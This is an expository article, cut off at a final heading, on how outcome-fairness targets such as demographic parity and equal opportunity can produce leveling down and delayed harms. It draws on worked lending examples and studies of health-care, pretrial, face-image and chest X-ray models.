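# How leveling down and delayed harms arise when systems optimize outcome-fairness targets

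## Fairness targets and what they leave out

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Banks, hospitals, employers and advertising platforms use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, extra medical care or an interview, and who sees a job advertisement. A model fitted purely for profit or accuracy can serve some groups much worse than others. One common remedy is a fairness target. The institution (whoever makes the decisions and tunes the system) picks a statistic, such as the approval rate, and requires it to be equal or nearly equal across groups.

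Because of how outcome-fairness targets are calculated, a system can meet one and still do harm. It may close the gap between two groups by making one of them worse off with no gain to anyone, which critics call leveling down. It may also close the gap through decisions that later hurt the disadvantaged group, as when a bank approves more loans to that group and many end in default.

### The rates and the gap

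Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups. Group A is disadvantaged, and the bank wants to improve how it treats this group. Group B is everyone else. The counts here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Applicants who would repay | 100 | 280 |
| Approved | 60 | 240 |
| Approved, and would repay | 50 | 210 |
| Selection rate | 60/200 = 30% | 240/400 = 60% |
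| True positive rate | 50/100 = 50% | 210/280 = 75% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share the system selects among group members who would succeed. In medicine, it is the share of people with a disease whom the system flags. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The parity gap is the difference between the groups in whichever rate the institution has chosen. This bank has a gap of 30 percentage points by the selection rate and 25 by the true positive rate.

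*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) later proposed equal opportunity to address two problems with demographic parity. Demographic parity lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the table, half of group A and 70% of group B would repay, so a bank that approved exactly those people would have a selection gap of 20 points. It would still satisfy equal opportunity, because its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups.

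### From a goal to an objective

"Be fair to group A" is not something a computer can maximize. A number is. Write U for the institution's profit or accuracy, and r(A) and r(B) for the chosen rate in each group. The constrained form of the objective is then

maximize U, subject to |r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the institution will tolerate. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, give this as the general shape of group parity criteria; a smaller ε means a stricter target. The alternative is the penalized form,

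maximize U − λ|r(A) − r(B)|

in which λ is a price on the gap. If the bank sets λ at $1,000 per percentage point, the 30-point gap in the table costs its objective $30,000, and the bank will give up as much as $1,000 of profit to remove one more point.

The two forms are closely related. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) solves the constrained problem by giving each constraint a penalty weight. The procedure fits the most accurate classifier it can under the current weights, raises the weight on whichever constraint that classifier violates most, and repeats until neither step changes much. This produces a random mixture of classifiers with close to the lowest error that the constraints allow. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to decisions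 with more than two possible outcomes.

Approvals are yes-or-no events, so the approval rate jumps as the model changes, but ordinary training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Developers therefore replace the rate in the formula with a smooth stand-in. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the difference in average predicted probability between groups. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, penalize differences between the groups' whole distributions of credit scores. Minimizing a stand-in may not produce the best decisions for the original objective. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work out the conditions under which it does.

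Neither form has a term for how the gap closes. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) explains that in lending, once the bank sets the selection rate in one group, the target determines the rate in the other. An institution can therefore satisfy a rule it adopted to help group A by changing how it treats group B.

### Why institutions adopted such targets

The best-documented case of the underlying problem comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programs that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's scores, inputs and objective at a large academic hospital, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified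 for the program automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a proxy for illness, without using race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so the predictions understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. The researchers simulated a corrected system by swapping healthier White patients just above a threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

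Cases like this explain the appeal of a parity target. Good intentions and a race-blind model are not enough, because other data can reveal group membership, as Hardt and colleagues point out. A parity gap is easy to check because an auditor needs only the decisions, the groups and, for equal opportunity, the outcomes, not access to the model. It also resembles a test that American employment regulators already use, the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The bank in the table would fail this test, with rates of 30% and 60%.

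Yet in the health-care case, enforcing demographic parity, the most popular target, would have moved places away from the sicker group. Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so their selection rate was already higher, at roughly 4.5% against 2.8% for White patients. Equal opportunity would have helped only if the hospital had counted illness, rather than cost, as the condition to detect. Changing what the algorithm predicted did reduce the bias, which the manufacturer had confirmed in its own national data. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an index combining health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

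### What a parity gap leaves out

The gap between two groups' rates doesn't show how high or low those rates are. A bank satisfies demographic parity exactly whether it approves everybody or nobody. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the usual criteria underspecified because any rate from 0% to 100% satisfies them, as long as the groups share it.

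The bank in the table could reach a selection gap of zero by raising group A's approval rate to 60% (360 loans in total), lowering group B's to 30% (180 loans), or moving both to 45% (270 loans). It makes 300 loans today. The gap is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Approving nobody would also close the gap. Profit will normally rule that out, but then the bank's profit determines the approval rate, and the applicants' welfare (how well off the decisions leave them) isn't part of the formula. Reporting habits make this worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that fairness reports tend to reduce the two groups' rates to a single figure for the difference, which hides who gained and who lost.

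The gap also doesn't measure what happens after the decision. Suppose the bank raises group A's selection rate to 60%, which means 120 approvals. Only 100 people in group A would repay, so even if the bank predicted repayment perfectly, at least 20 borrowers would default, compared with 10 now. A default damages the borrower's credit record and makes the next loan harder to get. Demographic parity counts those 20 approvals as benefits. Equal opportunity excludes them because the true positive rate covers only people who would repay. To match group B's rate of 75%, the bank must approve 75 of the 100 people in group A who would repay, and the rate is the same whether it also approves 10 people who would default or 60.

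*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists this failure to account for downstream consequences among the main limitations of group criteria, together with leveling down. Raising group A's approvals may still help, since many of the extra borrowers may repay and end up better off. Whether the group gains or loses on average depends on how far the bank raises approvals, and the fairness target does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

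### Leveling down and redistribution

When the better-off group's loss becomes another group's gain, the result is redistribution rather than leveling down. Suppose the bank has money for exactly 300 loans, the number it makes now. Demographic parity then requires a rate of 50% in both groups, or 100 loans to group A and 200 to group B. Group B loses 40 loans and group A gains them. People may still argue about whether this is just. The simulated correction of the health-care algorithm was also redistribution, because every place it gave to a sicker Black patient came from a healthier White patient.

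Leveling down means narrowing a gap by making one group worse off when that loss isn't needed for another group's gain. If the bank cuts group B to 30% and leaves group A alone, 120 people lose loans and nobody receives one. Leveling down is easier to miss when one group gains, because the change looks like a trade. Suppose the bank has enough money to make new loans without withdrawing any, and it moves both groups to 45%. Group A gains 30 loans and group B loses 60. This is also leveling down, because group B's loss only narrowed the gap and wasn't needed for group A's gain.

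Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same distinction, singling out losses "not causally linked" to another group's improvement. Their example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients. Its developers first reclassify some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary checks. Eventually they can't reclassify more Black patients without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, but a gap in recall remains. They can still shrink it by reclassifying some White patients from high risk to low, which misses more cancers among White patients without detecting any more among Black patients.

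The example assumes that the hospital has enough scans for everyone who needs one. If it could scan only a fixed number of people, the places taken from White patients might go to Black patients, and the same change in recall would be redistribution rather than leveling down. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing what else the institution could have done, as well as the rates. That can be disputed, because someone has to judge what counts as "an unacceptable loss of accuracy".

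In the extreme form of leveling down, every group ends up worse off. Hu and Chen prove that, for one standard type of classifier, tightening a parity limit can produce a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that some other policy is better for someone and worse for no one. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether equality achieved this way has any value. The argument that it has none is called the leveling-down objection.

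### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in 1975 that monetary statistics stopped being reliable guides once central banks used them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. Machine learning is unusually prone to this problem because training a model means optimizing a measure as far as possible. The resulting divergence between the measure and the goal it stood for is called the Goodhart effect. Baumann applies Goodhart's law to the health-care algorithm, which used cost as a proxy for illness. A parity gap is likewise a proxy for fair treatment of the disadvantaged group.

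Mittelstadt and colleagues describe leveling down as another example of Goodhart's law. A shrinking gap indicates that group A is doing better only as long as gaps shrink because group A is catching up. Once an institution optimizes the gap directly, it can also close it by making the better-off group worse off, so the gap is no longer evidence of how group A is doing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Leveling down fits the one it labels causal, in which the institution acts on a quantity that used to correlate with the goal but doesn't cause it.

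Delayed harm is closer to what the essay calls the extremal mechanism, in which optimization pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. As long as a bank lends mostly to people who will repay, approving more loans leaves more people better off. If the target drives approvals well past that point, additional loans may harm the average recipient.

How bad the effect is depends on the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Cutting group B's loans while leaving group A's unchanged is the weak form if the goal was group A's welfare, and the strong form if the goal was everyone's. Lending that damages group A's credit is the strong form in both cases. The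 theorems do not carry over directly to parity targets, because they concern a measure that an optimizer pushes ever further, whereas a parity gap stops at zero. The damage from a parity target depends on how the system closes the gap.

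## How the cheapest route to parity lowers the better-off group

An institution that has to close a gap will normally do so with the least loss to itself. Under demographic parity, that means both approving more people in group A and approving fewer in group B. A short calculation shows why, and a worked example shows how much of group B's loss does nothing to benefit group A.

### Two cutoffs instead of one

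Suppose a bank can estimate each applicant's probability of repaying a loan, p. The bank's expected profit on the loan, u(p), rises with p and equals zero at the break-even probability. Without a fairness target, the bank approves everyone above break-even, regardless of group.

Let β be the approval rate that the two groups share under demographic parity. Whatever β is, the bank will take the likeliest repayers in each group first, because they bring the most profit. Each group therefore gets its own cutoff, t_A or t_B, which is the repayment probability of the last person approved. Let g_A and g_B be the groups' shares of all applicants. If the bank raises β by one percentage point, it approves another 1% of group A, all with probabilities close to t_A, and another 1% of group B, all close to t_B. Its profit per applicant changes by about

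0.01 × [g_A·u(t_A) + g_B·u(t_B)]

As long as the bracket is positive, the bank gains by approving more people. Each additional person is less likely to repay than the one before, so the bracket shrinks as β rises, and profit peaks where

g_A·u(t_A) + g_B·u(t_B) = 0

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* gives the full proof, which also covers credit scores that move in steps.

For the two terms to cancel, the bank must lose money on the last loan in one group and make money on the last loan in the other, so one cutoff ends up below break-even and the other above it. (Both terms can be zero only if the approval rates were equal to begin with.) The lower cutoff must be group A's. If group A's cutoff stayed at break-even or rose, group B's approval rate would have to fall to group A's old rate or further, and the bank would be turning away profitable applicants when it could approve more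 people in both groups and still satisfy parity. So a bank that cares only about profit, and can make as many loans as it likes, will always respond to demographic parity by lowering the better-off group's approval rate.

An applicant just above break-even brings in almost nothing, so rejecting that person costs the bank almost nothing, and approving someone just below break-even costs about as little. The bank therefore makes these changes in both groups before it makes more expensive ones in either. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same logic for classifiers in general. A model is least confident about borderline cases, so changing those labels moves the fairness measure a lot and accuracy very little. Raising group A to group B's level would mean overriding the model where it is more confident. Relabeling people about whom the data contain little information also reduces accuracy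 very little, because the model's predictions for them were already close to guesses.

### A worked example

A hypothetical bank earns 1 on every repaid loan and loses 4 on every default. Its expected profit on a loan with repayment probability p is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, so it breaks even at p = 0.8. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with repayment probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0.75 to 1 in B. Without a fairness target, the bank approves 20% of A and 80% of B.

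Under parity, the bank approves the same share β of each group, so the cutoffs are 1 − β in group A and 1 − β/4 in group B. Because the groups are the same size, the condition becomes (1 − 5β) + (1 − 1.25β) = 0, which gives β = 0.32. Group A's cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.68, and the bank loses 0.6 on each loan at that new cutoff. Group B's cutoff rises from 0.80 to 0.92, where the bank earns 0.6 per loan.

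| Policy | Group A loans | Group B loans | Gap (points) | Profit | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 200 | 800 | 60 | 500 | 0.25 |
| Most profitable parity | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 0.16 |
| Parity by raising A only | 800 | 800 | 0 | −400 | −0.20 |
| Parity by lowering B only | 200 | 200 | 0 | 275 | 0.1375 |
| Floor of 32% for A alone | 320 | 800 | 48 | 464 | 0.232 |

Group A gains 120 loans and group B loses 480. The cutoffs move by the same distance, but group B has four times as many applicants near the break-even point.

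The last row shows a floor, which sets a minimum approval rate without requiring equal rates. Group A gets exactly the loans it gets under parity, group B keeps its 800 loans, and the bank earns 464 instead of 320. If a loan counts as a benefit to the person who gets it (a default can undo that later), the floor Pareto dominates parity. Parity reduces the bank's profit by 180. The new loans to group A account for 36 of that, and the other 144 comes from refusing people in group B who had an 86% chance of repaying, on average, which does nothing for group A.

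The bank has no reason to choose the floor, however, unless someone asks for it. Its instructions were to equalize the rates, and the most profitable way to do that is 32% for everyone. Raising group A to 80% would mean lending to people with a 20% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of 3 each.

The penalized form of the target, which puts a weight λ on the gap, has the same effect on a smaller scale. The bank moves each cutoff until moving it further would lose more than it saves in penalty, so that g_A·u(t_A) = −λ and g_B·u(t_B) = λ. With λ = 0.1, approval rates are 24% in group A and 64% in group B. The gap narrows by 20 percentage points, 16 of which come from the lower approval rate in group B.

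The common rate also depends on the relative size of the groups. If group A made up 10% of applicants, the common rate would be about 62%, because cutting loans to the much larger group B would cost the lender a lot, while lending to more of group A would cost little. Group B's rate would fall by 18 points. Group A's rate would triple, but its last borrowers would have only a 38% chance of repaying. If group A made up 90% of applicants, the common rate would be about 22%. Group B's rate would fall from 80% to 22%, while group A's would rise by less than two points.

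Equal opportunity has a smaller effect in this example, but in the same direction. The condition has the same form, except that the profit at each cutoff is divided by a weight that reflects how much an approval there adds to the group's true positive rate. The bank's true positive rates move from 36% in group A and 82% in group B to 52% in both. Approvals rise from 20% to 31% in group A and fall from 80% to 49% in group B.

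### How general the result is

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study pretrial detention, where a judge decides which defendants to hold until trial. They measure a policy's value as the violent crime it prevents minus a fixed amount for each person detained. Without a fairness target, the best policy is a single risk cutoff for everyone. They prove that under several fairness targets, including demographic parity (which they call statistical parity), the best policy is a separate cutoff for each group.

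Group-specific cutoffs are also optimal when the target is an equal false positive rate, which here is the share detained among people who would not have committed a violent crime. The proof is that any other policy must detain some lower-risk people while releasing some higher-risk people in the same group. Swapping them, in the right proportion, prevents more crime while keeping the number of people wrongly detained constant. The result also holds if the false positive rates only have to be within some tolerance of each other. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) extend it to any target that equalizes some measure of the groups' welfare, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Under their formula, parity in the loan example works like a subsidy of 0.6 on every loan to group A and a tax of 0.6 on every loan to group B.

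These results also apply when an institution doesn't set cutoffs deliberately. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) considers every possible decision rule, however a developer builds it, and identifies those for which neither performance nor fairness can be improved without reducing the other. For a wide range of fairness measures, and for partial as well as full fairness, these rules always consist of group-specific cutoffs. Any training method that searches well for the best trade-off will therefore move toward such cutoffs.

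Wilms and Heitz illustrate this with the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When an existing training method had to reduce the gap in selection rates to 5 points, it lowered one group's cutoff and raised the other's. It had no access to group membership, so other features in the data presumably stood in for the group. The cutoffs were less sharp than the theoretical optimum but followed the same pattern. Wilms and Heitz call this a single anecdotal observation, though they expect it to generalize.

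They also found that the optimal policy can be much less intuitive than raising the cutoff. In a synthetic example, the decision benefits people who would succeed and hurts those who wouldn't, like a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for everyone else. The target is equal average benefit across the two groups. As the target tightens, the institution's best policy first extends the treatment to everyone in the better-off group, including people it will probably hurt. To narrow the gap further, it withholds the treatment from the members of that group most likely to benefit. Baumann reports a related result for targets that equalize the success rate among the people selected, where the institution may do best by picking one group's least promising members.

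### When the target is an equal error rate

In the loan example, group A at least gains something. The bank was maximizing profit rather than group A's approvals, so it had room to raise them. When the target is an equal error rate and the system already makes as few errors as it can, there may be no similar room for improvement.

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) rank one outcome above another if neither group's error nor the gap between the two errors is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The outcomes that no other outcome beats form a frontier. If the algorithm can use group membership as an input, it can set each group's error independently, and everywhere on the frontier the group with the higher error already has the lowest error the data allow. Moving toward equality along the frontier therefore always means leveling down, by making more mistakes about the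 other group.

Equalizing error rates can do even more harm if the algorithm doesn't have access to group membership. In one of their examples, a yes-or-no score is wrong for 25% of one group and one third of the other. A system with access to group membership could equalize the error rates at one third by deliberately misjudging some of the better-off group. Without that access, the system has to treat everyone with the same score alike, so it can only equalize the error rates by ignoring the score entirely, which leaves both groups with a 50% error rate, the same as a coin toss.

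Liang and colleagues show that a policy that raises both groups' errors can lie on the frontier only if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group, as in the score example. They call such inputs group-skewed. If instead each group has the lower error under its own best rule, such a policy can't be optimal for anyone who cares about accuracy and fairness, however they weigh the two. Skewed inputs can arise when an institution measures the same things more accurately for one group, for instance because richer patients have better medical records. New data that removed the skew would also remove any case for making both groups worse off.

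### Tests with two fairness toolkits

Mittelstadt and colleagues checked whether ordinary fairness software levels down in practice. They used two popular free toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and started from the toolkits' introductory examples.

The Fairlearn example fits decision trees to the Adult data and enforces fairness with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the code three times, once each for equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates (the share of actual negatives that the model labels correctly). They also let the trees grow to a depth of 10 instead of 4, so that the models could tell the groups apart. In all three runs the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. The advantaged group was men for the selection rate and true positive rate, and women for the true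 negative rate.

The AI Fairness 360 test used a method that reweights the training examples before fitting the model. Here too, women's rate rose and men's fell. The dataset is identified as a German credit dataset in the text but as Adult in the chart's caption. Several of the toolkit's other code samples failed to improve fairness even on the training data.

The paper charts these results without stating the size of the changes, so they show little more than the direction of the effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues also acknowledge that a fall in men's rate is not by itself leveling down, because women's gain might have required it. In a separate test on the Adult data, they set a minimum selection rate instead. Women's selection rate rose to the level it had reached under demographic parity, while men's rate and accuracy did not change, so men's loss under parity was avoidable in that comparison.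 However, the Adult task only predicts incomes and allocates nothing, so it has no budget limiting the number of positive decisions, as a real institution may have.

Reporting only the gap and the accuracy would have hidden all of this. The loan table shows the same problem with profit in place of accuracy. Three policies have a gap of zero, and the most profitable of them looks clearly best, although it takes 480 loans from group B. The floor looks like a poor attempt at fairness because its gap is 48 points, even though group A gets the same number of loans under it as under the most profitable zero-gap policy.

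### When the number of places is fixed

If the institution must make a fixed number of positive decisions, group A receives the ones that group B loses. If the bank in the example had to make exactly 1,000 loans, the same number it makes without a target, it would give 500 to each group, and group A would gain all 300 loans that group B lost.

This effect depends on every place being filled, as in a hospital program with a set number of nurses. An upper limit on lending would not produce it. If the bank could make at most 1,000 loans, it would still choose to make 640 and leave the rest of the money unlent.

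Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the effects of parity when the number of people detained stays the same. They assumed that judges detain 30% of defendants. With a single risk cutoff, that meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Demographic parity brings both rates to 30%, so lower-risk white defendants are jailed in place of higher-risk Black defendants. The researchers estimated that the single cutoff would have released 17% of the people detained under demographic parity, and that violent crime by released defendants would be 9% higher. Under equal false positive rates, the figures were 14% and 7%. Part of the harm falls on the victims of those crimes, who belong to neither group of defendants.

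Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four other settings with fixed budgets. In each, a model ranks people or cases by need and the organization helps those at the top of the list:

- a county in Kansas offers mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail
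- San Jose, California, chooses which apartment buildings to inspect for safety
- El Salvador's education ministry supports the 10,000 students most likely to drop out
- a school crowdfunding site helps 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goal (a hypothetical program, based on real data)

The unadjusted models had large gaps in recall. In the jail setting, for example, recall for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each group to equalize recall on past data while keeping the total number selected the same, then applied these cutoffs to later data. The gaps shrank substantially. Precision, the share of those selected who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

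This is good evidence that parity can be reached with little loss of precision, but it is not evidence against leveling down, because the fixed budget had already ruled that out. When the list stays the same length and precision barely changes, the program reaches about as many people in need as before, and the places that one group loses go to the other. The bank in the loan example was free to lend less, and it cut its lending by 36%.

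Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss in accuracy was so small. A program that can help only a few people selects from the top of the ranking, where many of those just below the cutoff are also in need, so swapping people across it changes little. The models may also have predicted need about equally well in each group. The researchers expect larger losses where programs have more places or where the data are much less informative about one group. Program size might help explain the contrast with Broward County, where the assumed policy detained 30% of defendants, while El Salvador's program covered about 3% of students. It can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in Rodolfa and colleagues' jail setting stayed negligible at every list length they tried, and the two studies measured loss differently.

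## When trained models become more equal by getting worse

The bank in the loan example changed its cutoffs but not its estimates of who would repay. Developers can also train a model with a penalty for missing the fairness target, which changes the predictions themselves. In large neural networks, this can make predictions less accurate for every group, including the disadvantaged one.

### Why a large network has no training gap to close

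A penalty on unequal error rates applies to a model's errors on its training examples. If the model makes more mistakes about group A than about group B, the penalty pushes training toward a more even split. This only works if the model makes mistakes on those examples. Image-recognition networks have so many adjustable parameters that they can fit their training images almost perfectly, even with scrambled labels. Their error rate on those images is then close to zero in both groups, however unequal it is on new images.

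Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, make this precise by splitting each group's expected error into three parts. Noise (N) is error that no model could avoid, because identical cases can have different labels. Bias (B) is error from a model that systematically fails to fit the pattern. Variance (V) is the extra error from having learned from one limited sample. The gap is then

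|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

In a simple model, noise and bias cause most of the error. Both show up in the training data, where a penalty can balance them. In a large network trained on images with one label each, both are close to zero, so the remaining gap between groups is about |V_A − V_B|, the difference in their variance. A penalty on the training data cannot measure variance, because variance only shows up on images the network has not learned from.

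In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested MinDiff, a fair-training method in TensorFlow's toolkit. One task was to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. MinDiff improved fairness in small networks. In large ones, the gap on the training data fell to zero, which switched off MinDiff's penalty, so the method had almost no effect on new images. The same should happen with any fairness target based on errors, but not with demographic parity, which even perfect predictions can violate.

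If the penalty has nothing to act on, it is odd that so many fairness methods for images report smaller gaps. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier that guesses at random, or gives everyone the same answer, satisfies these targets perfectly. Anything that makes a network generally worse can therefore narrow the gap. Suppose a network is wrong about 20% of new cases in group A and 10% in group B, and a fraction q of its answers turn into coin tosses. An error rate of e becomes

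(1 − q)e + 0.5q

and the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − q. With q = 0.5, the error rates rise to 35% and 30%. The gap has halved and nobody has gained. Group B loses more, 20 points against 15, because it had more accuracy to lose.

Zietlow and colleagues suggest several ways developers may unintentionally make a model's predictions more random: a penalty may inject noise into the training steps, unsuitable synthetic images may mislead the network, or developers may stop training too early. They offer these only as possibilities because the methods are too varied for a single proof. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that the leveling down they analyze cannot occur if a model isn't expressive enough to treat the groups differently. General degradation can still occur in such a model.

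Simple models can also fail this way. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, added a fairness penalty to logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, and got Pareto-dominated results on US employment data. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that applying a fairness penalty to data held back from training also failed to produce fair results on new data. In one test on chest X-rays, a penalty brought the results for men and women closer together but widened the differences between age groups.

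### Seven methods on celebrity photographs

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photos labeled for features such as eyeglasses, gray hair and smiling. They compared each method with a similar network trained without it, using men and women as the two groups and averaging results over 13 features. Each table cell gives the percentage without the method, then with it. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the group that did better or worse on that measure, so the group with lower accuracy may not be the one with lower recall. The last two rows show the researchers' own remedy.

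| Method | Lower group accuracy | Higher group recall | Lower group recall | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the examples | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 89.5 → 89.4 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial removal of gender information | 89.5 → 88.1 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
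| Synthetic images to balance the data | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| g-SMOTE | 90.1 → 90.4 | 73.9 → 73.4 | 61.3 → 58.3 | 12.5 → 15.1 |
| g-SMOTE with adaptive sampling | 90.1 → 90.4 | 73.9 → 74.1 | 61.3 → 59.8 | 12.5 → 14.3 |

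The penalty on the recall gap, which uses average scores as a stand-in for recall, is the clearest case of leveling down. The gap fell by more than two thirds, but recall dropped by 18 points in the higher group and 9 in the lower one. FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, had the smallest gap but missed more than half of the cases in both groups. Its starting point was different because it used a smaller network and sharper images. The adversarial method lowered recall for both groups and widened the gap.

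All seven methods reduced the lower group's accuracy, and six also reduced the higher group's, while the seventh raised it by 0.03 points. The paper's main finding is that fairness methods degrade performance for all groups, but the results for recall are more mixed. Reweighting raised recall for one group and lowered it for the other, and domain-independent training, which keeps a separate final classifier for each group, raised it for both. Zietlow and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy because a classifier that always answers yes has perfect recall, but one that always answers no has high accuracy when the feature is rare. Whether those two methods helped depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, and in medical screening it is often much worse.

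If the gap comes from variance, the network needs more varied examples, especially of the group it handles worst. g-SMOTE makes them with a generative network that can turn an image into a list of numbers and back. Given a photo and a few similar ones with the same label, g-SMOTE picks a random point among their number lists and turns it into a new photo with that label. The adaptive version measures each group's accuracy on held-out images after each training step and adds new photos for the least accurate group.

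g-SMOTE raised the lower group's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, though in a second test with 10,000 training photos, the adaptive version raised it for 28 of 32 features. It also widened the recall gap and lowered the lower group's recall. An auditor checking equal opportunity would have rejected the only methods in the table that made the network more accurate for the group with lower accuracy.

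### Chest X-rays

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods on two large American collections of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. The main task was to predict that an X-ray shows no disease, and an error can delay a patient's treatment. For three methods that penalize unequal error rates, the researchers gradually increased the weight on the penalty. The gaps between ethnic groups closed at high weights, but no measure of performance improved for any group along the way, except that recall sometimes rose, but so did false positives. By the time the error rates were equal, the models had become much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

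The study also tested methods designed to improve results for the worst-off group directly. None beat simple balancing, which trains the network on equal numbers of examples from each group.

Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labeled as showing no disease, only 64.1% of those labels were correct. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Part of the measured age gap may therefore come from label errors. In that case, forcing the rates to match would equalize the models' agreement with faulty labels.

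In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got better results from some of the same data. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. Ordinary networks' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Two methods closed this gap with little change in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. One gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, and the other removes demographic information from the network's internal representation of the image.

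The two studies are easier to reconcile given that AUROC doesn't measure where a group's risk scores fall relative to a cutoff. If a model lowers all of one group's scores by the same amount, AUROC within that group stays the same, but fewer of its members pass a common cutoff. Zhang and colleagues note that training for equal error rates typically has this side effect. Yang and colleagues found a sign of it on the no-disease task, where networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in how well their risk scores matched actual risk. Some of the gaps may therefore have closed through what amounts to a change of cutoff. An equal miss rate with an unchanged AUROC could mean that the network finds more disease in older patients, or that it misses more in younger ones. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often levels down.

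Sometimes a fairness penalty has hardly any effect. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied one to a network that cleans up noisy X-rays before they go to a classifier. Changing the penalty's weight altered fairness only slightly and did not affect image quality.

### Parity that does not carry over

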